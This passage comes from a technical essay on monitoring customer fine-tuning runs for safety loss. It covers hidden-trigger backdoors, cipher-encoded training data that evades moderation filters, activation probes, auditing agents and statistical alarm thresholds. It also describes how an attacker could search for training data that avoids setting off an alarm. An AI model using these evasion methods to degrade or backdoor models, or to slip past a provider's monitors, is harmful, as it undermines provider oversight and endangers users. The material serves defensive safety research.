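With κ = 0.02, the rise is at most 10 percentage points. This would hold for a prompt with a hidden trigger only if the limit applied to every possible prompt, but the provider can measure only an average over some prompts. If the average is 0.02 and the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, the divergence on prompts with the trigger could be 20, which allows any behaviour.

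Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a penalty on this divergence, measured on the training data. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced misaligned answers from 19.8% to 1.6% after training on bad medical advice, and from 25.3% to 2.2% after bad legal advice. But with the penalty, the model failed to learn arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, reaching at most 1% accuracy, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty may block only unusually different tasks. The experiments did not include hidden triggers.

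Kaczér and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average by mixing in carefully chosen safe examples, equal to 5% of the original data, and the model still learned the arithmetic. However, they measured misalignment with standard questions, and the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that some could remain under other conditions. A provider that adds safe data to every run may therefore make an alarm based on standard questions less informative.

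A fine-tuned model can stay close to the original on ordinary prompts and still contain a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to stay close in this way. This mostly stopped refusal backdoors, which worked 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% in similar models without the constraint. But backdoors that made the model's answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training had broken.

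### Probes against encoded training data

An attacker can also encode harmful examples so that they look harmless to a data filter. The fine-tuned model learns to answer encoded harmful requests but may still refuse the same requests in plain English. If it does, probe prompts in plain English will miss the degradation, just as prompts without a trigger do.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested whether a probe could recognise the meaning of encoded requests from the model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B on harmless tasks and on data with different encodings. They trained one linear probe on activations from several of these models, taken at the last token of each prompt, and tested it on new prompts, including some in three encodings that the probe had not seen.

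| Monitor | Four encodings used to train the probe | Two new encodings of familiar types | One new type of encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 96.8% and 99.3% | 99.5% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4–99.9% | 99.7% and 88.5% | 99.7% |
| A separate frontier model | 45.8–100% | 100% and 80.7% | 100% |
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of encoded harmful requests that each monitor detected. The probe was the most consistent, even though the two language models had instructions to look for encoded messages. It was at least 99.6% accurate on the models fine-tuned for harmless tasks. Training on several fine-tuned models probably helped, since probes trained on a single model often lose accuracy after fine-tuning. Including encoded examples in the training data also helped, since a probe trained only on plain text did poorly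 on new encodings.

The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. They also note that they had not trained the probe against a newer kind of attack, which conveys forbidden information through the wording of harmless refusals. That attack could be harder to detect because neither the wording nor the meaning of the refusal is harmful.

The probe checked requests to finished models, so using it as an alarm during training would be a new application. The provider could run a fixed sample of the customer's training examples through each checkpoint and monitor the share that the probe flags. Early in the run, the model could not yet understand a new encoding, so the probe would probably detect little. If the share rose as the model learned the encoding, the alarm could detect that change even if the data were shuffled. The provider would have to set the threshold using healthy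 runs, because harmless fine-tuning can also shift a probe's scores.

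## Using alarms in a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service trains models for many customers, most of them honest. Before using an alarm, the provider needs to know what it can measure, how many false alarms it can tolerate across all its runs, and how it will respond to an alarm.

### What providers offer and check

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that researchers used for several of the experiments on safety loss. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and active customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, when OpenAI retires the original models. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini as available for that method, and *Deprecations* set that model's shutdown for October 23, 2026.

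Other companies offer more fine-tuning options. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed seven OpenAI models, including GPT-5 in a private preview, and four open models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), Anthropic offered only the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon.

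Databricks has scheduled its managed fine-tuning service for removal in August 2026 and recommends training in a general computing environment instead (*Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)*). Customers who run the training themselves also have to run any alarm. Such an alarm can protect an honest customer from an accident, but a dishonest one will switch it off.

Most published safety checks come before or after training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, such as illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks of the training data and the finished model, with thresholds that customers can't change. Once a customer deploys the model, Microsoft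 filters prompts and answers in real time and looks for patterns of abuse.

Microsoft has the closest published equivalent to a safety check during training. When a customer pauses a run on an OpenAI model, Microsoft tests the current checkpoint for safety before making it available. But the customer decides when to pause, and an attacker has no reason to do so. In reinforcement learning runs, Microsoft also shows customers the prompts, answers and grades at each checkpoint while training continues, so that they can notice a badly chosen grader or reward hacking. A safety alarm could use much the same system, with harmful probe prompts and a calibrated threshold added.

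No provider appears to have publicly disclosed a statistical safety alarm that runs during customers' jobs. A provider could well have one and keep it secret, since the details would help attackers.

### Who can measure what

The provider can measure everything discussed in earlier sections, from the training data to the model's activations and its answers to secret prompts.

Customers can monitor a run much less closely than the provider can. OpenAI and Microsoft show them the loss and the share of tokens predicted correctly, neither of which is a good measure of safety. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data, but it keeps only the last three and releases them only once the job succeeds. A customer who trains for ten passes therefore can't inspect the checkpoints from the first seven.

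Schreiber and Goldstein called on providers in 2026 to "expose checkpoint access and alignment monitoring tools". They wrote that OpenAI's service offered no access to checkpoints, although OpenAI's guide describes such access. This discrepancy may not have mattered in their experiment, because they made only one pass through the data, and the checkpoint at the end of that pass is the finished model. To stop early, a customer needs checkpoints within a pass.

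Even with more checkpoints, customers would have trouble measuring refusals. A content filter may block a harmful answer before the customer sees it, which would make the model look safer than it is. Sending 50 harmful requests to every checkpoint could also trigger the provider's abuse monitoring. The provider could solve both problems by running the probes itself and giving the customer the results.

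### The kind of audit an alarm could trigger

An alarm based on refusals can show that a model has become less safe, but not why. To find the cause, the provider could use an AI agent as an auditor. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one from Claude Sonnet 4 in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The agent can read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, write code and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

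They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, in more than 1,400 audits. All 13 models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attacks had evaded its existing defences. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were harmful and hidden among ordinary ones, it flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the harmful ones.

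The agent's main advantage over a fixed test is that it can adapt its questions to the training data. In one attack, the model answered harmful requests only when they were written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples, asked both models for help with a crime in that cipher, and got a harmful answer from the fine-tuned one. The same approach exposed backdoors whose trigger appeared in the data. The agent did worst on a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model, where the data contained no sign of the attack.

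The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent got right for each set of tools and each limit on how many audits of harmless models it could wrongly flag.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Benchmark of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
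| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and questions, with a second agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best detection rate at 1% false positives, 56.2%, is fragile. It comes from 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models, so 1% means a single false positive. Avoiding that one false positive would require a threshold so high that the agent would catch only 6.2% of attacks. Even if the true false-positive rate were 4.7%, 100 audits would produce at most one false positive about 5% of the time. This calculation understates the uncertainty, because the 100 audits covered the same five models 20 times each. The version with a second agent looks safer, since it caught about half of the attacks with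 no false positives.

Some of the false positives may have been partly right. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues note that a skilled auditor can talk even a harmless model into misbehaving, so a more capable agent may produce more false positives.

An audit with only the training data and questions cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. Ten such audits and a review would cost a little over $10, so a provider could afford to audit every finished model, and it probably should. A refusal alarm will usually miss a hidden trigger, so a provider that audited only the runs with alarms would miss the attacks that the agent is best suited to finding. The alarm is useful for deciding which runs to audit earlier, at a checkpoint in the middle of the run. Egler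 and colleagues tested only finished models, so how well the agent works on a partly trained model is unknown.

### Ten malicious runs in 10,000

Suppose a provider audits 10,000 runs, of which ten are malicious. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent flags about six of the ten malicious runs and about 100 of the 9,990 others, so only about one flag in 19 is correct. If the false-positive rate is actually 4.7%, there are about 470 false flags and only about one flag in 85 is correct. A flag can justify a closer look, but a provider that banned every flagged customer would mostly ban innocent ones.

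A safety alarm has a different base rate because it detects degraded models, which honest customers also produce. Cao and colleagues found a substantial rise in harmful compliance in more than half of their models trained on harmless data. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 10,000 runs degrade, and that the alarm catches 90% of them and flags 1% of healthy runs. It then flags 1,800 degraded runs and 80 healthy ones, so about 96% of the alarms are correct. Yet at most ten of those 1,880 runs are malicious. The provider can reasonably treat an alarm as a sign that the model needs attention, but not as evidence enough to conclude that the customer is an attacker.

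Auditing those 1,880 runs would separate the two groups less cleanly than the 1% figure suggests. The agent tends to overrate harmless runs with degraded safety, so its false-positive rate would probably be higher among them than among all harmless runs.

### Controlling false discoveries across runs

Even if the chance of a false alarm in each run is limited, a service with many runs can still have many false alarms. In the running example of 40 checkpoints, the threshold of 4,000 flags on average at most 1% of healthy runs, or 100 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 400,000 reduces this to at most 1 in 10,000.

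The higher threshold adds about one checkpoint to the delay if the failure rate has risen to 10%, and about 12 if it has risen only to 4%. The provider can therefore nearly eliminate false alarms and still detect serious damage with little extra delay. The auditing agent has no comparable option, because nobody can derive its false-positive rate from theory, and 100 audits are far too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000.

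Even with a strict threshold, the provider still needs to set the right healthy limit. If it would accept a 5% failure rate from some customer's model but keeps the limit at 2%, that model will eventually set off the alarm.

Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This suits a review team that can tolerate some wasted work. At the end of run k, or when it stops, let Mₖ be the value of its e-detector and let

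Eₖ = Mₖ / 40.

An e-detector's expected value is at most the number of checkpoints, so the expected value of Eₖ in a healthy run is at most 1. With K runs and a target rate α, the provider finds the largest number R for which at least R runs satisfy

Eₖ ≥ K / (αR),

and flags those runs. Statisticians call this rule e-BH, after the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The proof is short. A flagged run adds 1/R to the share of false alarms if it is healthy, and by the rule 1/R is at most αEₖ/K. Adding this up over all healthy runs and taking the expected value gives

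false discovery rate ≤ (α/K) · (number of healthy runs) ≤ α.

The runs don't have to be independent, which is convenient because many customers use the same original model, judge and pool of prompts.

For 10,000 runs and a target of 10%, the rule requires Mₖ to be at least 4,000,000/R. Each run needs 400,000 if ten runs stand out, but only 2,000 if 2,000 runs do, because 200 false alarms among 2,000 are within the target. The threshold adapts to how common degradation is, so the provider doesn't have to estimate this in advance.

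The rule compares many runs, so it is better for a weekly review than for deciding whether to stop one run now. It also does little to protect an individual customer, who may be one of the 200. A provider could use it to choose which runs to review, but should apply a strict threshold to each run before refusing to release a model.

### Matching the response to the evidence

When an alarm fires, the provider can start with minor, reversible responses and save drastic ones, such as cancelling the job, for strong evidence.

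One way to set the thresholds is by the cost of each response when the run is in fact healthy. A threshold of A affects at most 40/A of healthy runs. If a mistaken response costs c dollars, the average cost per healthy run is at most 40c/A. To keep this below a budget of b dollars, the threshold must be at least

A = 40c / b.

The table uses a budget of $1 for each response, which is less than 1% of the $120 average price of a run in Egler and colleagues' study. The table's $10 is roughly the cost of ten audits, and the other two costs are assumptions.

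| Response | Cost if the run is healthy | Threshold | Healthy runs affected, at most | Prompts needed at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the checkpoint with more prompts | $1 | 40 | all | 45 |
| Pause and audit | $10 | 400 | 10% | 70 |
| Roll back and retrain | $120 | 4,800 | 0.8% | 100 |
| Refuse to release the model | $10,000 | 400,000 | 0.01% | 155 |

Refusing a model costs a thousand times as much as auditing it here, but gathering enough evidence to refuse takes only about twice as many prompts. The provider can pause training while it gathers that evidence. The thresholds don't account for the harm from acting too late, so a provider whose model could be seriously harmful should pause earlier than the table indicates.

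**More prompts.** At a threshold of 40, the bound allows every healthy run to get extra tests, although in practice far fewer would.

Microsoft's service already lets customers pause and resume a run, so an automatic pause should be technically possible. A false alarm would then only delay the customer's run.

To roll back after an alarm, the provider needs a safe checkpoint, and one checkpoint per pass is too few. Saving more takes little storage with LoRA, which Microsoft uses, because the provider stores only the small added matrices.

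If the provider repeats the rest of the run unchanged, the model will probably degrade again. A lower learning rate, which makes each weight change smaller, may help. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of the misalignment. They used that rate for the whole run, so the result may not apply to a run that restarts partway through.

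Refusing to release a fine-tuned model can prevent a customer from launching a product, so the provider should base the refusal on more than one kind of evidence, such as the alarm, an audit and a human review. Banning the customer requires evidence of intent, which the alarm doesn't provide.

Microsoft does not charge for a run if the finished model fails its safety evaluation, so it pays for the wasted computation. Stopping a run after an alarm halfway through would save some of that money. The policy also lets an attacker try again for free, which is a good reason to limit the number of attempts.

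### Customers who want fewer refusals

Some customers have good reasons to change what a model refuses. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a defence ministry that wants fewer excessive refusals and a medical school that wants realistic but wrong advice for testing its students. In both cases, a refusal alarm could correctly detect a statistical change that the customer wanted.

A sensible solution is for the provider and customer to agree on exceptions before the run. Suppose the probe prompts cover ten kinds of harm, and the provider approves a customer for one of them. The alarm can ignore that category and keep the 2% limit for the other nine, which make up 90% of the prompts. The provider has to set the exception before it sees any results, because otherwise it could dismiss any inconvenient alarm by adding an exception afterwards.

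The remaining categories need close attention because training a model on one kind of harm can also make it harmful in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments show how an alarm with an exception could help the medical school. Training on reckless advice produced misalignment on their general benchmark in all 12 models, but only seven also became less truthful on TruthfulQA. In four of the six cases they analysed further, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task with no significant loss of truthfulness. An alarm that allowed bad medical advice but tracked truthfulness might have stopped those runs near that checkpoint.

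Attackers can also exploit exceptions, for example by falsely claiming to run a medical school. The provider would have to verify the customer's identity and purpose, and perhaps limit who can use the finished model.

### Privacy and record-keeping

Customers often fine-tune on confidential data, such as medical records or internal documents. An alarm based on the model's answers to the provider's own prompts works without anyone reading that data. Using an auditing agent, or a monitor that takes its probe contexts from the customer's data, does involve reading it. A provider could run the alarm on every job and tell customers in advance when it will use the other two methods.

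A provider can also keep too little information. Microsoft logs only whether a fine-tuned model is deployable. This protects customers, but a provider that kept no other results could not calibrate an alarm on past healthy runs, measure how often the alarm was wrong or explain an old decision. It could solve most of these problems by storing the number of failures at each checkpoint, along with the versions of the prompts and the judge. For a run in the example, this would mean storing 40 small numbers and no customer text.

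Two threads on OpenAI's developer forum show why records matter. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed the safety checks after training on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had made a change to prevent a recurrence. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset as unsafe without explaining what triggered the block. These individual complaints don't show how common such errors are, but a provider with good records could at least tell whether the model, the judge or the threshold had changed.

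### Appeals

An appeal should use new evidence. In the running example, the provider could test the disputed checkpoint on 200 new prompts and uphold the alarm if it finds ten or more failures. The provider would then uphold the alarm less than 1% of the time if the checkpoint's true failure rate were 2%, and more than 99% of the time if it were 10%.

New prompts cannot correct a judge that misreads the customer's style or subject, so people who did not see the original verdict should label some of the answers. The customer may also argue that the model is less safe by the provider's definition but suitable for its purpose. That is a request for an exception, which further testing cannot settle.

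### What an alarm reveals

To fix the data, an honest customer needs to know which kind of harm the alarm detected, but an attacker can use the same information to avoid detection next time.

Suppose an attacker has 100 blocks of training examples, one of which sets off the alarm on its own. The attacker can find it in seven runs by training on half of the remaining suspected blocks each time and checking whether the alarm sounds. At $120 per run, this costs $840. If the provider trains on the blocks in order and reports when the alarm sounded, a single run may narrow the search to a few blocks. The same information would help an honest customer find one bad data file.

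As a compromise, the provider could report the category of harm but not the time of the alarm, the prompts or the size of the statistic. Stopping the run immediately would still reveal the time, because the customer can see when the job ends. The provider could hide it by announcing pauses only at fixed points, though this would take some extra computation. It could also record alarms by customer. One alarm is usually an accident, but a customer who submits a series of slightly different datasets that each set off the alarm may be searching for one that doesn't.

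### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act is one law that could apply to monitoring during fine-tuning. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article doesn't mention fine-tuning runs or prescribe how often to measure a model, so it is open to interpretation whether a provider must monitor a customer's run, test the finished model or do both.

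Fine-tuning also complicates any rule that treats a model as less risky because it refuses dangerous requests. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described customer fine-tuning as "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's safety guardrails. A regulator that gives a provider credit for those guardrails could reasonably ask for evidence that they survive fine-tuning. A final evaluation would provide some of that evidence, and alarm records could show how often safety degraded during customers' runs and what the provider did about it.
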